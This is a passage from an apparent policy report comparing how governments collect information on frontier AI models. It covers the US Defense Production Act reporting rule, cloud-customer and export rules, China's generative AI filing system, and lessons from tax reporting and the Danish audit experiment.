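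New York is funding much of its technical capacity outside DIGIT. A new centre at Binghamton University, a public university, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The state announced it with $55 million in donations and capital, The Paypers reports. That is more than five times DIGIT's annual budget, but the comparison is loose because the money will presumably last several years. Testing models seems to cost far more than keeping a register of their developers.

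The European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, over ten times the eleven posts requested in California. Many of them promote AI research or help to apply other parts of the AI Act, so the total overstates the staff needed to process notices. But the Commission can also order changes to a model or recall it, and it would struggle to defend such an order in court without its own engineers.

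A shortage of experts may therefore help explain which instrument a government chooses, even if it does not explain whether the government acts at all. California's history is consistent with this. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance. SB 53 dropped the board and gave existing agencies small additional tasks. But industry opposition also contributed to this change, so a shortage of experts can't explain it alone.

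### Whether cost has stopped any government

No government without a rule appears to have cited the cost of running one as its reason. Governor Newsom often mentions the state budget when he vetoes a bill, but his veto message on SB 1047 did not mention the cost of the new board. President Trump presented the repeal of Biden's order as removing barriers to innovation.

Official reasons are weak evidence, as the two California bills show, but the budgets support the same conclusion. California and New York both funded this work while forecasting deficits so large that a few million dollars makes almost no difference to them. The California Assembly Budget Committee reports that the governor's January 2026 budget implied an operating deficit of $23 billion by 2029-30, which the final budget reduced to $8.4 billion. The New York State Assembly's *2026 Yellow Book* (2026) reports that when Hochul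 proposed DIGIT's budget, the state expected annual gaps rising from $6 billion to $12.5 billion.

A large state can spread the fixed cost of a reporting office over more taxpayers, but the amounts are too small for this to matter much. California's $2.7 million a year comes to about 7 cents per resident. A state with a million people that spent the same amount would pay $2.70 per resident, or less if it charged developers. All three states that have adopted a frontier law are among the six most populous, as the argument from cost would predict, but the other three, Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, could also afford an office and have not adopted a law.

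The United Kingdom is an even clearer counterexample to the idea that money and skilled staff are enough for a government to adopt a rule. In 2023, its government put an initial £100 million into the team that became the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and employs technical researchers. That is many times what New York has budgeted for DIGIT, but the UK still has no rule.

Cost may still matter for governments outside this comparison. A small or poor country might never consider a frontier AI law because its ministry has nobody who could draft one or read the filings. Such a government would have no vetoed bill or budget request to examine, so the absence of stated reasons is weak evidence about whether cost mattered. But this comparison is mostly between rich governments, and a reporting office costs them too little to explain why some have one and others do not.

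## The US reporting rule built on defence and export-control powers

A reporting office costs little, but it needs the legal authority to demand reports. Some governments may have adopted rules because they already had a suitable power and an agency used to exercising it. These governments can act within months, while others have to draft a bill and win a majority for it. If so, the pattern of adoption partly reflects what older laws happened to allow.

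The US federal rule of 2023 to 2025 is the main test, because the Biden administration built nearly all of it from existing law and institutions. The legal power came from a 1950 statute. The agency responsible was the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology.

### How an industrial survey became a reporting duty

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that presidents could make industry serve military needs. Its strongest part, Title I, lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Biden relied on a less prominent provision in Title VII, which lets the president demand reports and records from anyone when this is necessary or appropriate to administer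 the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

A 2012 executive order had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to the bureau. The bureau used it to survey defence suppliers about their staff, finances, production and supply chains. When Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, he therefore had the power, an agency to exercise it and a procedure for handling confidential answers, and did not need to ask Congress for any of them.

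Section 4.2 of the order, in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. A company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showed an intent to develop one, had to report on:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run it), and how the company guarded them;
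- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

The order left red-teaming standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Until the institute published them, companies had to report any tests they had run for four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

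The rule also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its ability to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to security, an ability that is hard to judge before the model exists. It therefore set interim technical conditions and required the Secretary to update them. The threshold for most models was 10^26 operations, the figure that the American state laws later used. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal networking.

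The two main thresholds fit together. A cluster running at half of its 10^20 peak would reach the training threshold in

10^26 / (0.5 × 10^20) = 2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 23 days.

The hardware duty let officials identify who could carry out a reportable training run in under a month, even if no such run was planned. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to clients, gives the peak speed of an H100 chip as 1,979 trillion operations per second, which implies that a reportable cluster would need about 50,000 chips. The firm expected some companies to build models and clusters just below the thresholds, as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just under an export limit.

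The note also reports that a Biden official said the training threshold was meant to exclude existing models and cover the next generation. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose details of future large models.

On 26 January 2024, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as possible developers. It did so 88 days after Biden signed the order, while every legislature in this comparison took much longer to act.

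### The proposal for quarterly reports

A survey reaches only the companies that officials already know about, and its answers soon go out of date. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent regulation in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal kept the main training threshold and changed several other terms.

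| Term | Order of October 2023 | Proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical peak | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Network inside the cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
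| Location of the cluster | A single data centre | No such condition |
| Timing of reports | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |

The changes to the cluster definition narrow the rule in some ways and widen it in others. The higher minimum network speed excludes clusters with slower networks, while dropping the single-site condition brings in clusters spread over several buildings. The new definition also measures speed without sparsity, a technique for skipping calculations that involve zeros. Nvidia's advertised speed for the H100 assumes sparsity. Without it, the chip's peak is half as high, so a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold instead of 50,000.

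Companies would have reported in two stages. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email the bureau to say whether it planned a large training run or a large cluster in the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions on the subjects listed in Biden's order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to supply missing information and seven days to clarify unclear answers.

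A developer planning to start a large run on 1 September would have to give notice by 15 April. If the bureau sent its questions on 1 May, it would have the answers by the end of that month, three months before training began. But a developer that decided in late April to start in June could wait until the July deadline to give notice, when the run would already be under way. The proposal gave the bureau no power to delay or stop either run.

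A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. These confirmations would have helped the bureau tell a company that had left the field from one that had forgotten to report.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them rich technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of two and a half full-time employees, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. The notice gives no separate cost in dollars because the bureau planned to collect the reports under an existing approval for its industrial surveys. At an assumed $150 an hour, the total would be $750,000 a year, or $50,000 for each of 15 companies, which is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

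Besides spending hours on reporting, a company takes a risk when it hands over details of its security and its models' dangerous abilities. The bureau called this information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. It was still looking for an answer nearly eight months after sending out its first survey.

Others objected to the rule's design. Omaar (2024) criticised its compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, submitted on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

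### Whether the Defense Production Act reaches AI

Opponents attacked the legal basis of the reporting duty before the bureau had collected any answers. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) describes a campaign in January 2024 by technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists against the use of emergency powers to compel disclosure. At a House hearing in March, Neil Chilson, a witness, said the president had no authority to impose such obligations on private companies. According to The Washington Times (2024), he argued that the order let the government monitor a whole industry for risks unrelated to production.

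In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) developed this into a full legal argument. The president may demand information only to administer the Act, which exists to ensure the country has the goods and services it needs for national defence. Congress defined national defence as military and energy production, homeland security, critical infrastructure and a few related activities. Past presidents used the Act to obtain things in short supply, such as minerals, ventilators and vaccines. AI is not in short supply, and Biden's order required information about models, not the production of more. Mehra concludes that the reports lacked the close connection to the Act's purpose that a federal appeals court required in 1996 when reviewing an order President Clinton had issued under another broadly worded statute.

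Mehra also raises the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read a statute as granting a power of great economic or political significance unless it clearly does so. It is doubtful that the doctrine would apply, because the Supreme Court has used it against agencies that claimed power over large parts of the economy, while this rule required paperwork from at most 15 companies. Mehra argues that compliance could be costly and delay products, but says that dollar figures were not readily available.

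The government replied that the defence industry already uses AI. According to the Federal Register notice, makers of aircraft, satellites and security software build AI models into their products, so the government needs to know which American companies could supply the most capable models, whether those models are reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. The bureau also wanted the results of dangerous-capability tests, because the government needs to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who use such models to develop weapons.

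Mehra's argument is weakest where she describes the order's aims. She cites concerns about bias, labelling and lost jobs, but these come from other parts of the order. The stated purpose of section 4.2 is the availability of reliable AI, including for national defence and critical infrastructure, and the dangers it lists for testing include biological weapons and the exploitation of software flaws. Mehra also concedes that the information power is broadly worded. She thinks courts would probably let a president require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to protect against foreign adversaries, which is close to part of what Biden's order did.

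Her argument is stronger against permanent reporting. An industrial survey normally describes an industry at one moment, while the proposed regulation would have required individual companies to report their plans every quarter, with no end date. The bureau's reasoning would also justify similar reports on almost any technology that defence suppliers use. A court would probably have upheld the January 2024 survey more readily than the regulation. Morrison Foerster left the question open in 2023, and no court ruled on it before the order ended.

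Some critics saw the reporting duty as a step towards broader government power over AI. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argues that the Congress of the 1950s did not mean to give presidents "control or licensing power" over technologies like AI. This misdescribes the reporting rule, which required nobody to get permission, but it is more reasonable as a warning about precedent. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the legal magazine Lawfare pointed out that Biden's order had made it harder for the company to argue that the Act does not cover AI. But Lawfare also called the move from collecting information to using Title I, the power Hegseth was probably invoking, "an enormous escalation". A court could accept the use of the Act to collect information without accepting the use of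 Title I.

### Revocation and the unfinished regulation

Just before Trump returned to office, Mehra advised him to narrow the order to foreign threats. Trump instead revoked all of it on his first day, 20 January 2025. The notes to the U.S. Code cite section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's actions together. Since a narrower version was available and had a better chance in court, legal doubts alone do not explain why the reporting duty ended.

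The bureau had not finished its regulation when Biden left office, and no company ever had to file a quarterly report. Public comment closed on 11 October 2024, which left 101 days to read the comments, revise the text and publish a final version before the change of president. AGORA's November copy of *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still lists the document as a proposal. Trump's action did not formally withdraw the proposal, but it removed the instruction that the bureau was carrying out. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with his own policy.

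Companies had to answer the January 2024 survey, but there appears to be no public account of how many replied, what officials learned or whether the department still has the files. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence, and this protection did not depend on Biden's order. The confidentiality protected trade secrets, but it also left supporters with no findings to cite when they defended the rule.

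Even if Trump had kept the duty, it could have lapsed, because most powers under the Act, including the power to demand information, expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and a lapse in October and November 2025. During that lapse, the bureau would have had no basis in the Act for demanding new reports. In August 2026 the next expiry date was 30 September. By mid-September it had moved to December, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026).

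The rule's penalties also came from the old statute it relied on. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information under the Act is $10,000, compared with $1 million for a single violation of California's SB 53. A bill to renew the Act for five years would raise the maximum to $100,000. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it had no counterpart in the Senate by August.

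### Cloud customers and exported model weights

The reporting duty covered American companies and people in the United States. A foreign company could still rent American computers over the internet and train a model on them. Biden's order addressed this gap using another existing law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets presidents regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. President Obama had declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and it was still in force.

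The order required the Commerce Department to propose that American cloud providers report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have to at least identify the customer and disclose the training run. Until the department chose a better test, a model would count if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the order's hardware threshold. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to give the same information to their American supplier, which would forward it to the department.

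The bureau published its proposal in January 2024 and combined these reports with a duty to verify customers' identities, much as banks have long had to do. Under the order, resellers would have to record each customer's name and address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses from which the customer logged in.

Requiring cloud providers to report on foreign customers is a form of third-party reporting, which tax authorities also rely on. It has a clear advantage over the domestic rule, because a foreign developer has little reason to tell American officials what it is training, while the cloud provider knows who is renting its chips and for how long. The provider does not necessarily know what the chips are being used for, however. To tell a training run from other heavy use, it might have to inspect customers' work more closely than either side would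 like.

The department had not finalized the proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order. The duty to report training runs came from that order and lost its mandate, but the duty to verify customers came from an order Trump had signed in January 2021 and could have continued.

The bureau went further in its last week under Biden, publishing the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025 under its ordinary export-control powers. Most of the framework concerned chips, but it would also have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developers had made the weights public. It included exceptions for companies from close allies.

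This was the closest the federal government came to a general licensing rule based on training compute. It fell short of licensing as defined here because a developer needed permission only to send a model's weights out of the country. The developer could train the model, release it in the United States, and sell access to customers abroad without permission, as long as the weights stayed on American computers.

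Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. Two days before that date, the department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it. The framework lasted only 118 days, even though it was a published regulation and not just a proposal like the reporting rule. Even if the bureau had made its reporting rule final in time, a new administration could have dealt with it in the same way.

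### Chip exports and the limits of the bureau

The bureau still learns a good deal about AI hardware from chip exporters, who must name the buyer and describe the intended use when they apply for a licence. These filings cover only chips that leave the country, so the bureau learns nothing from them about the domestic data centres where the leading American developers do most of their training.

Several bills would add to this information. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and would require exporters to tell the bureau if chips were diverted. The Remote Access Security Act, also introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to foreigners who use American chips through the cloud. It comes closer to oversight of training, since the bureau could require some foreign customers to get a licence. The bill to renew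 the Defense Production Act would create a subcommittee to study how AI and other new technologies affect national defence. None of the three appears to require an American developer to report a training run.

The bureau would have limited capacity for oversight in any case. In fiscal year 2024 it had about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff to handle export controls on goods ranging from machine tools to chips, including tens of thousands of licence applications a year. That budget was about 18 times what New York gave DIGIT, but it had to cover far more work. The second Trump administration asked Congress to increase the bureau's budget by more than half for 2026.

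Receiving reports from 15 companies, or 60 quarterly notices a year, would not have strained the bureau. It can still run much larger collections. In November 2026 it and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to 3D printing in the defence industry, according to Newsroom America. Understanding the AI companies' reports would have been harder. The bureau's staff know export law and industrial supply chains, but they would have had to rely on specialists elsewhere in government to judge whether a developer's red-team tests were any good. As in California and New York, a lack of expertise limited the agency's ability to use reports much more than its ability to demand them.

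### Quick to adopt, quick to repeal

The argument from existing powers is right that using them is faster than passing a new law. Biden's order led to a compulsory survey in 88 days. California took 15 months to go from the veto of SB 1047 to a law in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it.

Existing legal powers are a much weaker explanation of which governments adopt rules. The EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois all passed new laws, so a ready-made power is not necessary. Such a power was also not enough to keep the US federal reporting duty in force after January 2025. California and New York gave the work to existing agencies, which may have made their laws easier to pass, but those agencies could not have required the reports on their own authority.

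The Trump administration has not given up its defence and export-control powers. Phillips reported that in September 2026 Trump said the Defense Production Act and other existing laws were enough to rein in dangerous AI, while experts warned that nobody had tested them on frontier models. The export-control directive of June 2026, which barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, relied on the same kind of powers as the rescinded framework. That month's executive order explicitly rules out licensing, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls a later framework, which the administration has not published, "de facto" licensing.

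Grabow (2026) criticises this flexibility in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complaining that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. Officials who can impose a rule without a new law can also withdraw it that way, as India's technology ministry did in March 2024 when it dropped its permission requirement after two weeks.

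A statute would probably have lasted longer, because Republicans held only 53 Senate seats in 2025 and would normally have needed 60 votes to repeal it. But Biden would have faced the same 60-vote threshold to pass one in 2023, when Democrats had a smaller Senate majority and Republicans controlled the House. His realistic choice was probably between a rule that the next president could cancel and no federal rule.

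## Building on internet regulators and tax offices

China also based an AI rule on existing powers and, unlike the United States, has kept it. Its internet regulator already required companies to file details of their recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, news or products a user sees. In August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, China extended that filing system to chatbots and other generative AI.

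None of the eleven governments in this comparison has its tax office collect frontier AI filings, although tax offices seem like good candidates for similar reuse because they already collect reports from nearly every company in a country.

### How China extended algorithm filing

The Cyberspace Administration of China supervises online content and data security. Together with the police and industry ministries and the market regulator, it issued rules on recommendation algorithms. These took effect on 1 March 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people had to file within ten working days of starting it. The provider entered its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and text for publication in an online system.

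The legal change in 2023 was small. The Interim Measures on generative AI require providers of services with the same kind of public influence to complete a security assessment and then file under the 2022 rules. The regulator needed no new agency, filing system or definition of who was covered. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a discussion by specialists in Chinese technology policy, also describes the measures as building on existing laws.

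In practice, the filing became much more demanding. A company could launch a recommendation service first and file afterwards, but officials examine a generative AI service before its launch. The Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a city guide for companies that have to file, sets out the steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial office of the internet regulator and receives a filing form.
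2. It assesses its own service, prepares the documents and sets up test accounts.
3. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or changes what the model can do, and submits again.
4. If it passes, the case goes to the national regulator, which reviews the documents and tests the model a second time.
5. The regulator issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list. A company that fails at the national stage has to start a new filing.

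The company has to explain how its algorithm works, what data it trained the model on and how it reviews content. It also submits the security assessment, the user agreement, the privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials get test accounts with and without content moderation, so they can compare what the public would see with what the model would produce without it. New York requires companies to provide far less information when they register.

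Companies that only connect their product to someone else's filed model have an easier route, which Chinese officials call registration rather than filing. They register with the local office and do not have to submit a security assessment. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a product combining generative AI with older kinds of algorithm needs two filings, one with the national regulator and one with the provincial office.

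The list has grown quickly. It had 64 services in December 2023 (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). Companies completed 446 filings in 2025, about 37 a month (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By 28 February 2026 the list had 796 filed services, and there were another 481 registered applications (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, 2026). The regulator announced 72 more filings and 49 more registrations for March and April (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026), bringing the totals to 868 filed services and 530 registered applications by the end of April.

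The European Commission, by comparison, deals with around 18 models above its threshold, if Epoch AI's list is roughly complete. China's provincial offices do much of the extra work, since they carry out the first review.

### Public influence as the trigger

The duty to file depends on public influence, not training compute, and the materials listed in the Guangzhou guide do not include a compute figure.

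In July 2026, the regulator announced that seven AI services that run on mobile phones had completed their filings, among them Apple's, Samsung's and Huawei's. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly bulletin, lists all seven. Models that run on a phone have to be small. One with 3 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (10^13) = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

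which is less than a fiftieth of the EU's threshold and about one 550th of the American one. The phone maker must still file if it offers the model to the Chinese public.

The documents also reflect the regulator's main interest, which is political content. A list of blocked keywords helps an official judge whether a chatbot will produce forbidden political content, but it is little help in judging whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes political requirements as increasingly part of how companies in China design and run AI systems.

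This suggests that the choice of agency affects what a government asks about. China's internet regulator is responsible for online content, so it wanted to know which services reach the public. The US Bureau of Industry and Security is responsible for exports and the defence industry, so it asked about large training runs, computing clusters and theft of model weights. A government that reuses an agency may therefore get a rule quickly, but one that covers only some of its concerns.

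### Whether filing amounts to approval

China calls its system a filing, but in most respects it works like an approval. Officials test the product and can reject it or make the company change it. Beijing's city government announced in February 2026 that it had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Companies would have little need for such guidance if they only had to fill in a form. By the time of the announcement, Beijing had 216 filed models, more than any other city or province.

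The regulator's published lists cover only the services that passed. Without the number of failures and withdrawals, nobody outside the government can tell whether it rejects many services or approves nearly all of them after some changes. Either would fit the steps in the Guangzhou guide, but the difference would matter a lot to a developer.

A company that skips the filing risks having its product taken offline. In a 2025 campaign, Shanghai's regulator treated unregistered AI services as one of six kinds of violation and had about 2,700 non-compliant AI agents taken down, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). A national campaign that began in April 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents in its first phase. Failure to file was one of its main targets, but the total also includes products with weak content filters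 or missing labels, so it doesn't show how many had failed to file.

App stores also help officials. Merits & Tree reports that Huawei added a check of filings and labels to its store during the 2026 campaign. Services must display their filing number, so a store can compare it with the public list without any technical knowledge of the model. Any companies that evade the regulator will struggle to reach many phone users if the stores reject them.

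China seems to require approval for AI services offered to the public, although it calls the process "filing". It does not license the training of frontier models.

### What the existing filing system explains

China fits the argument from existing institutions better than any other case in this comparison. The agency, the legal basis and the filing website were all in place before ChatGPT appeared, and companies were used to filing. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the Chinese legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin similarly trace the country's AI rules to tools it developed for social media, online games and e-commerce.

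But these institutions explain the speed and form of the rule better than the decision to have one. China's government already controlled what newspapers, websites and social media could publish, and chatbots that answer political questions were an obvious next target. The government would probably have found a way to control them even without the algorithm filing system. A strong internet regulator is also not enough to produce such a rule. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, gained wide powers over online platforms under the Online Safety Act of 2023, but Parliament has not asked it to keep a register of AI models.

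China's experience also limits what can be concluded from the US reporting rule. Both governments acted without a new statute, but China's regulator does not risk an opponent of its rule winning the next election.

China still has no general AI law. Its cabinet, the State Council, announced in 2023 that it would work towards one. In 2026 it again planned to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), and the national planning agency repeated the promise in July. The legislature has been more cautious, planning to step up research on AI legislation that year, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*.

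None of the ten bills before the legislature's standing committee in August 2026 was a general AI law, according to *Roundup* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua. The closest was a revision of the road traffic law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles. In November the committee considered ratifying the agreement that creates a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) again lists no AI law among the bills.

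The filing system may have reduced the pressure for a general law, since the government can already block a chatbot it dislikes. Zhi and Dai defend China's approach of starting with targeted rules and passing a general law once conditions allow. They also want the legislature to move the rules on algorithm registration and security assessments into higher-level law, which would make them easier to enforce. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on China's latest five-year plan says, less flatteringly, that the state often puts off sweeping legislation until problems become highly visible.

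### What a tax office could offer

Tax offices have far more experience with compulsory reporting than the agencies that now receive frontier AI filings. New York came closest to using a tax office when it gave the work to its financial regulator. The table shows what a government would gain by using its tax office.

| What a reporting regime needs | What a tax office already has | Where it falls short |
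|---|---|---|
| A way to identify developers | A tax number for each company | A foreign developer may have no taxable business in the country |
| Reports at fixed times | Annual and quarterly returns | A company can train and release a model between two returns |
| Secrecy | Strict limits on disclosing what companies report | The same limits can stop it from passing a report to a safety agency |
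| Penalties | Fines for late or false returns | Many fines depend on the tax owed, and a compute report involves none |
| Checks | Auditors who examine invoices and accounts | Auditors are not trained to judge a training run or a red-team test |
| A revenue figure | Declared income, often for a whole corporate group | Tax law may define revenue differently from the frontier laws |

The revenue figure would be especially useful in the three American states that set a $500 million threshold. A tax office there could use returns it already holds to identify the companies above that threshold, but it could not tell which of them had trained a frontier model.

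Annual returns would also arrive too late. If an American company whose tax year is the calendar year trains a model from February to April 2027 and releases it in June, its return for 2027 is due in April 2028, ten months after the release. The EU's deadline for notice is two weeks. A tax office could ask for compute figures every quarter, but it would then run a separate reporting scheme and lose part of the benefit of reusing its returns.

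The lack of a safety mandate is harder to fix. Tax officials collect information to assess tax, so a report that changes nobody's tax bill would be a low priority. They would also have no obvious reason to read a safety framework and no way to tell a good one from a bad one. At most, a tax office could count compute while another agency handled the risks.

### The Danish audit experiment

Tax research offers good evidence on how far a government can trust what people report about themselves, which matters for any compute-reporting rule. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with the Danish tax authorities on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who had filed income tax returns. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, the tax authorities sent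 letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

Tax offices normally audit people they already suspect, who may evade far more than the average taxpayer. By auditing people at random, the researchers could estimate evasion in the whole population.

The results depended heavily on who had reported the income. Evasion was close to zero for income that a third party also reported to the tax office, as an employer does with wages. It was substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. An earlier version of the study, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts the evasion rates at 0.3% and 37%. It also found that third parties reported 95% of all income. Of every 100 kroner earned, Danes therefore evaded tax on roughly

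(95 × 0.003) + (5 × 0.37) = 0.29 + 1.85 ≈ 2.1 kroner.

The 5% of income that was self-reported accounted for nearly 90% of the evasion. The true share may be even higher, because auditors can miss income that leaves no records.

These figures suggest that Danes comply mostly because they would be caught if they didn't, and much less because they are unusually honest. Workers know that the tax office has their wage figures from their employers, but they can hope it never finds out about cash from a side job.

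### Developers' reports and cloud providers' reports

Only the developer currently supplies the figures in reports on frontier AI, much as only the worker reports cash from a side job. A report from the cloud provider would let regulators check the developer's compute figure, as an employer's report lets a tax office check a worker's wages. The American proposal on cloud customers used this idea, but only for foreign customers.

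The benefit comes from a higher chance of detection. Suppose a developer faces a $1 million fine, the maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53, if officials discover an unreported training run. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected fine is $50,000. If a cloud provider's report raises that chance to 95%, the expected fine rises to $950,000, which is a much better deterrent but still less than 1% of what GPT-4 cost to develop.

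Tax offices also match reports from several sources. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 57 million chip-hours if H100s work at half their peak speed, the rate in the European Commission's example. If a developer split the run equally between two cloud providers, each would see only half of it and have no reason to think the customer had reached the threshold. An office that received both reports under one identification number could add them up, as a tax office does for a person with two employers.

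But an employer knows exactly what wages it paid, while a cloud provider knows only how long the chips ran, and not always what they were used for. If the chips in this example reached 30% of their peak speed instead of 50%, the same 57 million chip-hours would produce only 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A more serious problem is that some of the largest developers have no third party to report on them. Google and xAI train models in their own data centres, so they count their own chip-hours, like self-employed people whose income nobody else reports. A government could ask chip makers and electricity suppliers for their sales figures instead, but these would show how much computing power a developer had, not how the developer used it.

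Cloud providers may also be less independent than employers. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A provider that profits from a developer's success has some reason to accept a lenient reading of the rules, though filing false reports would be a large risk for such companies.

The Danish evasion rates do not apply to AI developers. A taxpayer saves money on every krone left off the return, but a developer gains from understating its compute only if the lower figure falls below a threshold. A developer well above 10^26 FLOP therefore has little reason to understate its total by a third. Officials could also examine every frontier developer because there are so few, whereas Denmark could not audit every taxpayer.

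Even perfect cloud reports would confirm only how much compute a developer used. No outside company routinely records whether a developer ran its safety tests properly or noticed a dangerous ability, so developers would still report that part of a safety disclosure themselves. Third-party reporting is therefore most useful where the legal duty concerns compute, as in the EU.

### Taxes on tokens and compute

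A tax on AI computation would create records that officials could use for oversight, even if it were meant only to raise money. Interest in such taxes grew in 2026 because governments depend heavily on taxing work. The US government expected to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes that year, compared with $404 billion in corporate taxes, so it could lose a great deal of revenue if AI replaced many workers. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) gives these figures and surveys the proposals.

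Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, suggested taxing the tokens that a model processes. Steyer proposed "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data that large AI companies process. Senator Mark Kelly wanted AI companies to contribute to a fund for workers, but left open whether this would be a tax. OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital gains or corporate income, or new taxes related to automated labour. None of these proposals would tax training compute, and as of May 2026 nobody had introduced an AI tax bill in Congress.

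The cost of Steyer's tax depends heavily on which fraction of a cent is charged per token, and he does not specify one. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, processes more than 180 trillion tokens a day, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). At a tenth of a cent per token, the tax on that volume would be $180 billion a day, which no company could pay, while at a millionth of a cent it would be $1.8 million a day.

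Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a think tank, doubts that a tax office could even define a token. He has a point, because developers divide text into tokens in different ways, and a company could lower its tax bill by using longer ones. The objection is weaker if governments use token counts for information rather than taxation. Companies already count tokens to bill their customers, and a rough count would show whether use of a model had grown tenfold.

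A token tax would also record inference, which compute thresholds leave out. Running a dense model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 20 billion parameters and Doubao's traffic would use about

2 × (2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^14) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

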